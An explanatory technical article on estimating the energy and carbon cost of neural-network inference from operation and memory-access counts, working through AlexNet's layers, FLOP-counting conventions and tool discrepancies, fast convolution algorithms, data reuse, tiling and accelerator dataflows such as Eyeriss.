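# Estimating the energy and carbon cost of neural-network inference from operation and memory-access counts

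## What does it mean to estimate a network's energy by counting?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label for what the photograph shows, through a very large number of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers that the program multiplies by. Inference means running the trained program on new inputs, and each run uses electricity. That electricity can be measured with a power meter or estimated on paper. The network's design determines how many multiplications and additions a run needs, and the chip's design then determines how often numbers must move between the arithmetic units and memory. Multiplying each count by an assumed energy per operation or transfer and adding the results gives an estimate in joules. Multiplying that estimate by the carbon intensity of the local electricity gives the emissions in grams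 of CO2.

### What a layer computes

A network consists of layers, each of which takes in a set of numbers and passes a new set to the next. Activations are the numbers a layer receives or produces for a particular input. Weights are numbers fixed during training and reused for every input. Fully connected and convolutional layers together account for over 99% of the operations in the leading image networks examined in *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks using Energy-Aware Pruning* (Yang, Chen and Sze, 2016).

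In a fully connected layer, each output is computed from a weighted sum of all the inputs. Suppose a layer has two outputs and three input activations, 1, 2 and 3. If the weights for the first output are 0.5, 1 and −1, its sum is 0.5 + 2 − 3 = −0.5. If the weights for the second are 2, 0 and 1, its sum is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. The layer uses each of its six weights once. Han, Liu and colleagues (2016) write the general case as b = f(Wa + v) in *EIE*, a paper on a chip for such layers. Here a is the list of inputs, b the list of outputs, W the table of weights, v a list of constants (zero in this example) and f a simple function applied to each sum. The most common f replaces negative numbers with zero, so the two outputs become 0 and 5.

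A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across a larger grid of inputs. For example, the input might have rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 1), and the filter rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the top left corner, the filter covers 1, 2, 0 and 1, and the weighted sum is 1×1 + 0×2 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 2. One step to the right the sum is 5, and the two positions below give 1 and 2. The layer produces these four outputs with only four weights, because it uses each weight in four multiplications. A fully connected layer with the same nine inputs and four outputs would need 36 weights. A real convolutional layer has many filters, and each filter has a separate grid of weights for each input grid, such as the three grids that make up a colour image.

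Both layers repeat one step, the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies a weight by an activation and adds the product to a running total. The fully connected example takes 6 MACs and the convolutional one takes 16. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part, so a MAC usually counts as two FLOPs. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second and describes a device's speed.

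AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, has 61 million weights and needs 724 million multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per image, according to the survey *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Counting each MAC as two FLOPs gives 1.45 billion FLOPs. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) lists 1.42 billion. But *Resource-aware Deep Learning for Wireless Fingerprinting Localization* (Cerar, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2022) counts a MAC as two FLOPs in its formula for fully connected layers and as one in its formula for convolutional layers. A published FLOP count can therefore be off by a factor of two before it is converted to energy.

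Batch size is the number of inputs that the chip processes together. With a batch of 16 images, a chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all 16. The MACs per image stay the same, while the weight fetches per image fall to a sixteenth. Batching adds delay, because the first image must wait for the rest of the batch. Han and colleagues consider this delay unacceptable for tasks such as spotting pedestrians from a self-driving car.

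### Energy and power

One inference uses an amount of energy, measured in joules (J). Power is the rate at which the chip uses energy, measured in watts (W), and one watt is one joule per second. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour, which is 3,600 J, and a kilowatt-hour is 1,000 Wh.

Han and colleagues give the example of a network with a billion connections that must fetch a weight for each one from external memory, at 640 picojoules per fetch (a picojoule, pJ, is a trillionth of a joule). The fetches for one run use 0.64 J. At twenty runs a second, the memory alone draws 12.8 W, far more than a phone can sustain, and uses 12.8 Wh in an hour.

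### The memory hierarchy

Each MAC needs three reads (the weight, the activation and the running total) and one write (the new total), and the energy these take depends on where the numbers are stored. Registers, right beside the arithmetic units, hold a few kilobytes at most and take little energy to read. SRAM, the on-chip memory used for caches and buffers, holds more but takes more energy per access. DRAM is outside the processor and holds gigabytes; HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is the stacked kind of DRAM beside large accelerators. *A Method to Estimate the Energy Consumption of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one DRAM access takes as much energy as 200 MACs. Chip designers therefore try to fetch a number once from a high-energy level of memory and use it many times from a low-energy one, a practice called data reuse. Convolutional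 layers are well suited to data reuse because the filter can stay in the registers while it slides over the input. A fully connected layer uses each weight only once per input, so it can reuse weights only when the batch holds more than one input.

### Two formulas

The bottom-up estimate prices arithmetic and memory separately:

E = N_MAC × e_MAC + Σ over memory levels (accesses × energy per access)

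N_MAC is the number of MACs, and e_MAC is the energy of one MAC. The energy coefficients are e_MAC and the energy per access at each memory level. *DOSA* (2025), an automatic method for designing accelerator chips, uses nearly the same equation. *Quantized Transformers for Massive MIMO Precoding with Automatic Resolution Tuning* (2026), a paper on networks for radio antennas, divides each layer's energy into computation, weight transfer and activation transfer. This is the same sum, with the energy of moving data grouped by the type of data.

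The two small layers above can serve as a test. We assume 4.6 pJ per MAC and 640 pJ per DRAM access, and that every weight, input and output moves to or from DRAM exactly once. We ignore the memory levels that use less energy per access.

| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| MACs | 6 | 16 |
| Weights + inputs + outputs | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 | 4 + 9 + 4 = 17 |
| Arithmetic energy | 27.6 pJ | 73.6 pJ |
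| DRAM energy | 7,040 pJ | 10,880 pJ |
| Total | 7,068 pJ | 10,954 pJ |

The convolutional layer does 2.7 times as much arithmetic but uses only 1.55 times the energy. Memory access accounts for over 99% of the energy in both columns. Layers this small reuse little data, so memory's share is smaller in real layers, but it is still too large to ignore. Some estimates omit it anyway; *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding* (2025) counts only arithmetic, at 4.6 pJ per MAC and 0.9 pJ per plain addition.

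The efficiency estimate needs only one coefficient:

E = FLOPs ÷ (FLOPS per watt)

A watt is one joule per second, so FLOPS per watt is FLOPs per second divided by joules per second, or FLOPs per joule. Dividing a number of FLOPs by this figure gives the energy in joules. For a GPU (a graphics processor, the usual hardware for neural networks) rated at 445.7 billion FLOPS per watt, AlexNet's 1.42 billion FLOPs come to about 0.003 J.

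The drawback of this simplicity is that the single coefficient doesn't separate memory energy from arithmetic energy. Desislavov and colleagues obtain theirs by dividing a GPU's peak FLOPS by its rated power. That rating covers the whole card, including memory, so the formula assigns every FLOP the same share of memory energy whatever the layer does. If the fully connected layer in the table set the coefficient, at 12 FLOPs for 7,068 pJ, the estimate for the convolutional layer's 32 FLOPs would be 18,847 pJ, which is 72% too high. The error could be larger for AlexNet. Sze and colleagues calculate that its 724 million MACs could require nearly 3,000 million DRAM accesses with no data reuse and as few as 61 million with the best possible reuse, even though the FLOP count is the same in both cases.

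Desislavov and colleagues accept that real efficiency varies with the workload but consider the approximation good enough for trends. That seems fair for their purpose, since they plot a decade of growth on a logarithmic scale, where a twofold or threefold error hardly shows. The approximation is harder to justify for estimating how much energy one network uses on one device. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) makes the related objection that such estimates rest on theoretical efficiency rather than measured power, so their accuracy in practice is uncertain.

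A unit error can distort an estimate more than any of this. Cerar and colleagues give the example of a three-layer network that needs 0.312 million FLOPs per pass, run for 100 passes over 10,000 training samples on the GPU that performs 445.7 billion FLOPs per joule. Dividing the total FLOPs by the GPU's efficiency gives 0.7 J for the forward passes. The chapter prints "0.7 W", and its carbon figure of 0.175 g is correct only if the 0.7 is in watt-hours. At the chapter's 250 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, 0.7 J produces about 0.00005 g, so the printed figure is 3,600 times too high.

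### Why count instead of measuring

Measuring a network's energy use requires a finished network, the chip it will run on and permission to attach instruments. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) point out in *FLOPs vs Real Work* that developers often lack this permission, because measuring energy needs specialised profiling software and direct access to the physical machine. The FLOP count, however, can be calculated from the architecture alone.

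Designers often need to estimate a network's energy before the network exists. They must choose the number of layers and the number and size of the filters, and nobody will train and meter every combination. In 2016 Yang and colleagues complained that researchers had no means of estimating a network's energy at the design stage. Chip designers likewise compare hundreds of accelerators that have not been built. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) gives a procedure for estimating one layer's energy "before any hardware is in hand". The procedure is to count the operations and the bytes, work out which of them limits the layer's speed on the chosen chip, and multiply the power typical under that limit by the running time.

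Counting also shows how much energy each part of a network uses, which a reading for the whole device does not. Yang and colleagues ranked AlexNet's layers by estimated energy and pruned them in that order, starting with the highest and setting unneeded weights to zero. They report a 3.7-fold reduction in energy with less than one percentage point of accuracy lost. That reduction is itself estimated from the same counts, so any errors in the counts affect it too.

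### From chip designers' tables to Green AI

The approach began with chip designers. Horowitz (2014) argued in *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* that power had replaced transistor count as the main limit on computing performance. Machine-learning researchers soon began using his rough figures for the energy of single operations and memory accesses. *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) used them to argue for networks that replace most multiplications with additions, which need very little energy. Han and colleagues, including Horowitz, used a similar table to show that fetching weights from DRAM takes more energy than the arithmetic. Also in 2016, a framework by Chen and others combined counts of MACs with counts of accesses at each memory level. Yang and colleagues extended it and put an estimation tool online. The main concern in this work was battery life in phones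 and wearable devices.

*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) uses counting for a different purpose, to help the field judge research by its efficiency as well as its accuracy. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, between 75% and 90% of the papers from each conference aimed at accuracy. *Green AI* compares possible measures of efficiency, looking for one that stays stable between laboratories, over time and across hardware. Carbon emissions depend on the local electricity supply, electricity use depends on the hardware, and running time depends on the hardware and on whatever else the machine is doing. The number of weights doesn't depend on any of these, but networks with equal numbers of weights can do very different amounts of work. AlexNet has more weights than ResNet, a later image network, but needs far fewer operations.

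Schwartz and colleagues recommended that researchers report the FLOP count, which anyone can derive from the additions and multiplications in a model. A version of their article appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. They acknowledged that the count ignores memory, which can add energy and expense, and that two implementations of the same model can do different amounts of work.

Their argument does not fully support the use that others have made of it. They chose FLOPs over electricity use because a FLOP count does not depend on hardware. Converting that count into energy requires assumptions about a specific device, so the result depends on hardware too. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026) orders the common measures from abstract to hardware-specific: parameters, then FLOPs or MACs, then energy, running time and carbon emissions.

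Later experiments have cast doubt even on using the count to rank networks. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) found it a poor measure of efficiency for convolutions on a GPU, and Barba Roque and Cruz confirmed on a newer GPU that layers with equal FLOPs can take very different times. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a study of language models for programming tasks, found that models with similar FLOPs can differ vastly in energy use. But in one of its tasks, predicting security vulnerabilities in code, FLOPs and energy did rise together, and choosing a language model by its FLOP count worked about as well as using an energy model fitted to measurements.

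## How many operations does each layer perform?

### Fully connected layers

Each output of a fully connected layer takes one MAC per input. A layer with I inputs and O outputs therefore needs

MACs = I × O

and has the same number of weights. AlexNet's first fully connected layer, FC6, turns 9,216 inputs into 4,096 outputs. That takes 37.7 million MACs on 37.7 million weights.

### Convolutional layers

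A convolutional filter produces one output at each position where it stops, so the count begins with the number of positions. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) derives it along one axis: the filter starts at one edge and moves until it touches the other, and the output size is the number of steps plus one. An input 4 wide leaves a filter 3 wide room for one step, which gives an output 2 wide. The stride is the distance the filter moves at each step, and padding is a border of zeros around the input. For input size I, filter size K, stride S and padding P on each side,

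output size = (I − K + 2P) ÷ S + 1

with the division rounded down if it leaves a remainder. AlexNet's first layer slides filters 11 wide over an image 227 wide with a stride of 4 and no padding, so its output is (227 − 11) ÷ 4 + 1 = 55 wide. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) lists the same layer with an input of 224 and an output of 55. Without padding, an input of 224 would give only 54, and the layer's MAC count would be 3.6% lower.

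Designers call the input grids channels. Every output takes one MAC per weight in the filter, counted over all the channels, so the whole layer needs

MACs = output height × output width × filters × kernel height × kernel width × input channels

where the kernel is the filter's grid for one channel. The last four factors give the number of weights, and the layer uses each weight once per output position. AlexNet's third layer, CONV3, has 384 filters of 3×3×256. A padding of 1 keeps its output at the input's size, 13×13. It needs 13 × 13 × 384 × 3 × 3 × 256 = 149.5 million MACs, four times as many as FC6, on only 0.88 million weights.

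The fully connected formula is a special case of this one, in which the filter is as large as the input and so has only one position. The 9,216 inputs of FC6 are 256 channels of 6×6, and each of its 4,096 outputs is in effect the result of applying its own 6×6×256 filter.

Some layers split their channels into groups, and each filter covers only one group's channels. With G groups, the MACs and weights both fall by a factor of G. AlexNet has two groups in its second, fourth and fifth layers. Overlooking them gives a count of 1,135 million MACs for the network, which is 57% too many.

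Depthwise convolution is the extreme case of grouped convolution, with one channel per group. Its filters don't combine channels, so designers follow it with a pointwise convolution, whose 1×1 filters combine all the channels. With CONV3's dimensions, the depthwise step would need 13 × 13 × 256 × 3 × 3 = 0.4 million MACs and the pointwise step 13 × 13 × 256 × 384 = 16.6 million. Together they would need 8.8 times fewer MACs than the ordinary layer, in line with the eight- to ninefold saving that *MobileNets* (2017) reports for a family of networks built this way and sized for phones.

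### AlexNet layer by layer

| Layer | Filters or size | Output | MACs (millions) | Weights (millions) | MACs per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONV1 | 96 of 11×11×3 | 55×55 | 105.4 | 0.03 | 3,025 |
| CONV2 | 256 of 5×5×48 | 27×27 | 223.9 | 0.31 | 729 |
| CONV3 | 384 of 3×3×256 | 13×13 | 149.5 | 0.88 | 169 |
| CONV4 | 384 of 3×3×192 | 13×13 | 112.1 | 0.66 | 169 |
| CONV5 | 256 of 3×3×192 | 13×13 | 74.8 | 0.44 | 169 |
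| FC6 | 9,216 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 37.7 | 37.75 | 1 |
| FC7 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 | 16.78 | 1 |
| FC8 | 4,096 × 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.10 | 1 |
| Total | | | 724.4 | 60.95 | |

The convolutional layers do 92% of the arithmetic with less than 4% of the weights. The MAC totals agree with those of Sze and colleagues, who give 666 million for the convolutional layers and 58.6 million for the rest. The table's unrounded total is 60,954,656 weights. Including the network's 10,568 biases, the constants added to each sum, brings this to 60,965,224, which is exactly the parameter count in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*.

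### Biases, activation functions and pooling

Adding a bias takes one addition per output. AlexNet's eight layers have 659,272 outputs, so the biases add 0.05% to the 1,449 million FLOPs of the MACs. The most common activation function, which replaces negative sums with zero, takes about as many operations as the biases. Smoother functions need more, and *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) counts three FLOPs per value for a sigmoid and six for a GELU. Even at six FLOPs per output, the activation function would add less than 0.3% to the FLOPs of AlexNet's MACs.

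Pooling shrinks a grid by keeping, for example, only the largest value in each 3×3 window. Finding the largest of nine values takes eight comparisons, so AlexNet's three pooling layers need about a million.

Normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, is the largest of these extras in AlexNet. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* puts it at 12 million FLOPs after the first layer, or 0.8% of the network's total. Counting only MACs therefore underestimates AlexNet's total by one or two per cent, far less than the errors that follow.

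### One FLOP or two

According to Desislavov and colleagues, hardware manufacturers count a MAC as two operations when they state a chip's FLOPS, but computer vision papers usually count it as one. The researchers therefore doubled the vision papers' figures. Without this correction, dividing the operation count by a manufacturer's FLOPS per watt gives an energy estimate half as large as it should be.

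Pirnat, Bertalanič and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Sustainable Deep Learning for Wireless Fingerprinting Localization*, a paper on locating a radio transmitter from its signals, count two FLOPs per MAC in every layer. The inconsistency already noted in the formulas of Cerar and colleagues arose in their follow-up chapter, which dropped the factor of two for convolution and also for pooling. The chapter's example network takes a 100×100 image with three channels. It has one 3×3 filter with a padding of 1, a 2×2 pooling layer with a stride of 2, and four fully connected outputs. The two sets of formulas, without their small terms for the activation function, give these FLOP counts:

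| Layer | 2022 formulas | Chapter's formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 550,000 | 280,000 |
| Pooling | 22,500 | 12,500 |
| Fully connected | 20,004 | 20,004 |
| Total | 592,504 | 312,504 |

The chapter's figure of 0.312 million follows from its own formulas, which count one FLOP per MAC for convolutions but two for fully connected layers. This mixed convention roughly halves the total and distorts the comparison between layers. The convolution performs 27 times as many MACs as the fully connected layer, but its FLOP count is only 14 times as large. On AlexNet, the mixed convention would give 783 million FLOPs instead of 1,449 million and nearly double the fully connected layers' share, from 8% to 15%.

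Yet both publications give the same totals for three full-sized localisation networks: 345, 535 and 2,479 million FLOPs. Convolutional networks cannot have the same totals under both sets of formulas. The chapter probably reuses the earlier paper's figures, along with the energy and CO2 results that depend on them.

More than one research group has made this mistake. Barba Roque and Cruz replicated a study and found that its published code leaves out the factor of two that appears in its formula. *RF-DETR* (2025), a paper on detecting objects in images, recounts the operations in a rival network, LW-DETR, and reports 1.9 times the published figure. It attributes the difference to the original figure being in MACs but labelled FLOPs.

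### What counting tools leave out

Most researchers count operations with software. Mirończuk (2025), in *Different ways of counting PyTorch model FLOPs (library compilation)*, ran eight tools on the same image network and input size, Wide ResNet-50-2 at 244×244. The table's last column gives each result converted to MACs for one forward pass.

| Tool | Printed result (billions) | MACs (billions) |
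|---|---|---|
| torchinfo | 14.38 multiply-adds | 14.38 |
| deepspeed | 14.38 MACs, 28.81 FLOPs | 14.38 |
| calflops | 14.38 MACs, 28.81 FLOPs | 14.38 |
| flopth | 14.42 "FLOPs" | 14.42 |
| ptflops | 14.45 MACs | 14.45 |
| fvcore | 14.47 "FLOPs" | 14.47 |
| PyTorch's built-in counter | 86.00 FLOPs, including the backward pass used in training | about 14.3 |
| thop | 43.35 MACs | 43.35 |

Seven of the eight counters agree to within about 1% once their units match. The conversion for PyTorch's counter assumes that the backward pass takes twice as much work as the forward pass. The count from thop is almost exactly three times too high, and Mirończuk doesn't explain why. The documentation for Meta's fvcore library states that it counts a multiply-add as one flop and adds that "Flop is not a well-defined concept", but a reader who sees only the printed label can't tell which convention it uses.

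The tools are therefore reliable for standard convolutional networks, apart from the label, but they do worse on unusual operations. *SOLAR* (2026) reports a test of two of them on KernelBench, a set of 270 GPU programming problems. fvcore returned a non-zero count for 202 problems, returned zero for 46 and failed on 22. ptflops returned a non-zero count for 228, returned zero for 39 and failed on 3. The zeros occur because the tools don't count element-wise operations, such as adding two grids value by value. Leaving these out hardly changes the total for AlexNet, but a program made up only of such operations gets a count of zero.

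Custom layers cause larger omissions because many counters hold one rule per standard layer type and skip any layer without a rule. *Mixture of Efficient Diffusion Experts Through Automatic Interval and Sub-Network Selection* (2024) attributes an error in the published count for an image-generating network to such an omission. The network used a custom version of attention, an operation that relates every part of the input to every other part, and the counting tool did not count the central multiplication in that operation. The tool reported 99.8 billion MACs, while a count by hand gave 108.78 billion. fvcore avoids much of the problem by recording the basic operations that a network executes, whichever layer they belong to.

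Counters can also overcount. In Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training language models, the FLOP counter calculated the operations in certain parts of a model as if they worked on longer lists of numbers than they did, which inflated the count about threefold. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports that the error came to light because the inflated count implied that the GPUs were running at 54% of their peak rate, while their hardware counters indicated 26%. The corrected count implied 18%, which still didn't match the hardware counters.

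Hardware counters offer a way to check operation counts without relying on a formula. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small Nvidia computers, used Nvidia's profiler to count the additions, multiplications and fused multiply-adds (MACs executed as one instruction) that a GPU performed, with each fused multiply-add counted as two FLOPs. However, Hobbhahn, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found signs of both undercounting and overcounting in the profiler he used.

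Networks with the same name may also differ. *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares networks that several public collections offer under the same names. One collection's SqueezeNet 1.0 needed 2.31 times the FLOPs of another's, apparently because the second collection had published the lighter version 1.1 as version 1.0. In the ResNet V2 family, differences of more than 85% arose mainly from different input sizes.

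### Fast algorithms

The formulas assume that the chip carries out every multiplication in the weighted sums. Software libraries for GPUs and ordinary processors often use algorithms that reach the same result with fewer. Lavin and Gray (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted a method by the mathematician Shmuel Winograd to small filters. Suppose a filter with weights 2, 1 and 1 slides over the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5. The two outputs are 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 and 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, which takes six multiplications. Winograd's method needs four products:

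- (1 − 3) × 2 = −4
- (2 + 3) × (2 + 1 + 1)/2 = 10
- (3 − 2) × (2 − 1 + 1)/2 = 1
- (2 − 5) × 1 = −3

The first output is −4 + 10 + 1 = 7 and the second is 10 − 1 + 3 = 12. The bracketed sums of weights don't depend on the input, so the software can compute them once and reuse them.

In two dimensions, computing a 2×2 block of outputs from a 3×3 filter takes 16 multiplications instead of 36, or 2.25 times fewer. A 4×4 block takes 36 instead of 144, or four times fewer. The saving is smaller when the blocks don't fit the output exactly. CONV3's 13×13 output needs 49 blocks of 2×2, some of which extend past its edge. With these blocks, Lavin and Gray's formula gives 77.1 million multiplications, 1.94 times fewer than the direct method. With 4×4 blocks, it gives 56.6 million, 2.64 times fewer. Computing outputs in blocks also requires extra additions to prepare the inputs and combine the products,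 but with 2×2 blocks there are under a million of these for CONV3, because the filters share the prepared inputs and the channels share the final step.

Lavin and Gray ran a network of 3×3 convolutions on a GPU with a peak of 6.96 trillion FLOPS. Dividing the direct method's FLOP count by the running time gave 9.49 trillion FLOPS, which is above the GPU's peak because the GPU did less arithmetic than the direct method requires.

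The fast Fourier transform (FFT), an older method, converts the image and the filter into a form in which convolution becomes point-by-point multiplication. Sze and colleagues suggest it for filters larger than 5×5 and Winograd's method for those 3×3 or smaller. FFT convolution takes a lot of memory. To match the multiplication count of Winograd's 4×4 blocks, a standard FFT implementation needs tiles of at least 64×64, which expand each 3×3 grid of weights from 9 numbers to 4,096, compared with 36 for Winograd's method.

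Users rarely choose between these methods. According to *RepVGG* (2021), Nvidia's cuDNN library and Intel's MKL enable Winograd's method by default for 3×3 filters with a stride of 1, but the library and the hardware determine which layers use it. *Pagoda* treats the FLOP count as a property of the network, independent of the hardware. This is true of the count from the formula, but not necessarily of the operations a chip executes. A bottom-up estimate that assumes 149.5 million MACs for CONV3 could overstate the layer's arithmetic energy by a factor of two or more on a GPU that uses Winograd's method, and it would omit the additional memory traffic.

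## How often must each layer read or write memory?

A layer's shape determines its number of MACs, but the number of memory accesses also depends on the chip and the order in which it does the work. A chip with a large buffer can fetch a value once and keep it until its last use, but one with a small buffer may have to discard the value and fetch it again. The shape alone gives only upper and lower limits on the number of accesses.

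### The two limits

In the counts below, a word is one stored weight, activation or running total. The upper limit assumes no reuse, so every MAC requires three DRAM reads and one DRAM write. CONV3 performs 149.5 million MACs, so it would need 598 million accesses.

The lower limit assumes perfect reuse, meaning the chip reads every weight and input once and writes every output once. CONV3 has 884,736 weights, 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 inputs and 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 outputs, for a total of 992,896 words. The same calculation for FC6 gives 37.8 million words, nearly all of them weights.

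| Millions per image | CONV3 | FC6 |
|---|---|---|
| MACs | 149.5 | 37.7 |
| DRAM accesses, no reuse | 598.1 | 151.0 |
| DRAM accesses, perfect reuse | 0.99 | 37.8 |
| The same with a batch of 64 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Perfect reuse cuts memory traffic by a factor of 602 for CONV3 but only by a factor of four for FC6. FC6 does a quarter as much arithmetic as CONV3, yet its minimum traffic is 38 times as high.

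Batching narrows this gap. With a batch of 64, FC6 needs 37,748,736 ÷ 64 = 589,824 weight reads per image. Its 9,216 inputs and 4,096 outputs bring the total to 603,136 words per image, 63 times fewer than without batching. CONV3's traffic per image falls only by a factor of eight, because every image has its own activations and these make up most of the traffic as the batch grows.

Sze and colleagues give a lower limit of 61 million DRAM accesses for all of AlexNet, which is almost exactly its number of weights. Reading each layer's inputs and writing its outputs would add 1.1 million accesses. With a batch of 64 images, the total would fall to about 2 million accesses per image, more than half of them for activations.

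### Three kinds of reuse

Sze and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a layer can use a number more than once.

Convolutional reuse comes from sliding the filter across the input. In CONV3, each weight is used at 169 output positions, and an input away from the edge falls under the same filter at nine positions. Feature-map reuse comes from applying many filters to the same feature map, or grid of activations. CONV3 has 384 filters, so one input can be used in 9 × 384 = 3,456 MACs. Filter reuse comes from processing images in batches. With a batch of 64 images, each CONV3 weight is used in 169 × 64 = 10,816 MACs.

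FC6 has no convolutional reuse, but each of its inputs serves 4,096 outputs.

A chip can also reduce DRAM accesses by keeping running totals beside the arithmetic unit. Each CONV3 output is the sum of 2,304 products, and the chip writes only the final sum to DRAM. All these methods of reducing accesses must share the same small amount of on-chip storage.

### Tiling and dataflow

Tiling means splitting a layer into pieces whose data fit on the chip. A small example shows what it costs. A filter of three weights slides along a row of ten inputs and produces eight outputs, which takes 24 MACs. The limits are 96 accesses without reuse and 10 + 3 + 8 = 21 with perfect reuse. Suppose the chip computes four outputs at a time and holds one weight at a time:

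1. It reads inputs 1 to 4 and the first weight, and performs four MACs, one for each running total.
2. It replaces input 1 with input 5 and the first weight with the second, and performs four more.
3. It replaces input 2 with input 6 and the second weight with the third, and performs the last four.
4. It writes the four outputs to memory.

This tile moves six inputs, three weights and four outputs, or 13 words. The buffer needs room for nine: four inputs, four running totals and one weight. The second tile repeats the procedure with inputs 5 to 10, so the layer moves 26 words. The five extra words are inputs 5 and 6, which both tiles need, and the three weights, which the chip reads twice. Other tile sizes give other totals:

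| Outputs per tile | Buffer size (words) | Inputs read | Weights read | Outputs written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 24 | 24 | 8 | 56 |
| 2 | 5 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 26 |
| 8 | 17 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |

Pellauer, Kwon and Krishna give general formulas for such loops in *Introduction to Dataflow for Deep Learning Accelerator Design*. Their formula for the inputs, outputs + tiles × filter length, counts one input too many per tile, so it gives 14 for two tiles instead of 12. The last term should be tiles × (filter length − 1).

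The order of the work matters as much as the tile size. Suppose the chip keeps all three weights, the three inputs under the filter and one running total. It finishes one output, drops the oldest input, reads the next one and repeats. This order transfers the minimum of 21 words with a seven-word buffer, whereas the nine-word buffer needed 26 transfers.

Designers call such a plan a dataflow. The first plan is weight-stationary, because a weight stays in place while inputs and running totals change. The second is output-stationary, and it works so well here because the whole filter fits in three words of storage. CONV3's weights would take 1.8 MB at 16 bits each, so a small chip could not keep them all in place.

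*Eyeriss* (Chen, Emer and Sze, 2016) proposed a compromise, the row-stationary dataflow. The chip has many processing elements, each an arithmetic unit with a little storage. One element holds a row of filter weights and slides it along a row of inputs. For a row of three weights, nine MACs use three weights, five inputs and three running totals, or 11 words. A weight-stationary element would handle 19 words for nine MACs (one weight, nine inputs and nine totals), and so would an output-stationary one.

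Sze and colleagues compared the dataflows by simulating AlexNet with a batch of 16 on designs of equal chip area. In the convolutional layers, the row-stationary design, which the same group invented, used 1.4 to 2.5 times less energy than the others. A design that replaced local registers with a larger shared buffer had the lowest DRAM energy, but its total energy was still fairly high because most of its accesses went to that buffer. Counting only DRAM accesses would have made it look like the most efficient design.

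### What one chip achieves

*Eyeriss* (Chen, 2017) describes a working row-stationary chip with 168 processing elements and a 108 kB shared buffer. To run AlexNet's five convolutional layers on a batch of four images, the chip moves 15.4 MB to and from DRAM. At two bytes per word, that is 1.9 million words per image, or 0.0029 accesses per MAC. The same layers would need 2,663 million accesses per image without reuse and 1.63 million with perfect reuse at this batch size.

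The chip therefore comes within a fifth of the lower limit, though compression helps. The activation function turns many activations into zeros, and the chip stores each run of zeros as a short code. This saves nearly 30% of the DRAM traffic for activations in CONV1 and nearly 75% in CONV5.

The chip draws 278 mW at 34.7 images per second, or 8 mJ per image, not counting the DRAM. According to Chen's simulations of CONV1 and CONV5, the multipliers and adders use less than 10% of this power and on-chip data movement uses up to 45%. The bottom-up formula omits the clock network, which synchronizes the circuits and uses much of the remaining power.

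A buffer of this size can also capture most of the gain from batching in a fully connected layer. For a batch of 64 images, a chip could compute FC6's 4,096 outputs in five groups, reading each weight once and the inputs once per group. Each group needs about 52,500 words of storage for its running totals, which fits in 108 kB, whereas the 262,144 totals for all the outputs together would not. The traffic comes to 640,000 words per image, 6% above the minimum.

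### The method of Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues built these ideas into a general procedure. The user supplies a layer's shape, the number of bits in each weight and activation, and their values. The arithmetic energy can be calculated directly from the MAC count, but the energy of moving data is harder to calculate.

The procedure first looks for an efficient dataflow. In the row-stationary case, it cuts the filters and feature maps into chunks and varies the number of filters, channels, rows and images in a chunk. It looks for the lowest-energy combination that fits in every memory level. With a larger chunk of activations, each weight is used more times per fetch, but there is less room for filters, so each activation is used fewer times. The best division differs from layer to layer because, for example, a wider filter leaves less room for everything else.

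The dataflow determines how many bits the chip reads and writes at each memory level, and the bottom-up formula uses these counts. In Yang and colleagues' example, a DRAM access takes as much energy as 200 MACs, an access to the shared buffer as much as six, an access to a neighbouring processing element as much as two, and an access to an element's own registers as much as one.

Reducing the bitwidth (the number of bits per value) of both weights and activations from 16 to 8 cuts multiplication energy to a quarter, because that energy grows with the width of each input. It also halves memory traffic if the dataflow stays the same. But smaller values allow larger chunks, so the search for the best dataflow has to run again.

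The last adjustment is for sparsity, the share of values that are zero. Yang and colleagues assume that the chip skips a multiplication if either input is zero and that it compresses zeros before moving them. The compressed size depends on where the zeros are. With a code that stores the length of each run of zeros, the sequence 0, 1, 0 takes twice as many bits as 0, 0, 1. An exact count therefore requires simulating the layer with the actual weights and activations.

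Their online tool avoids the simulation with two approximations. It assumes that a zero takes one bit to store and any other value takes one bit more than its usual size, so 16-bit numbers take nine bits on average when half of them are zero. It also multiplies the shares of non-zero activations and weights, so if 50% of the activations and 40% of the weights are non-zero, it counts 20% of the MACs. Its results for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a later image network, are 2.5% and 2.6% below the simulator's. This agreement shows that the approximations are good, but not that the model matches a real chip, because the tool and the simulator use the same model.

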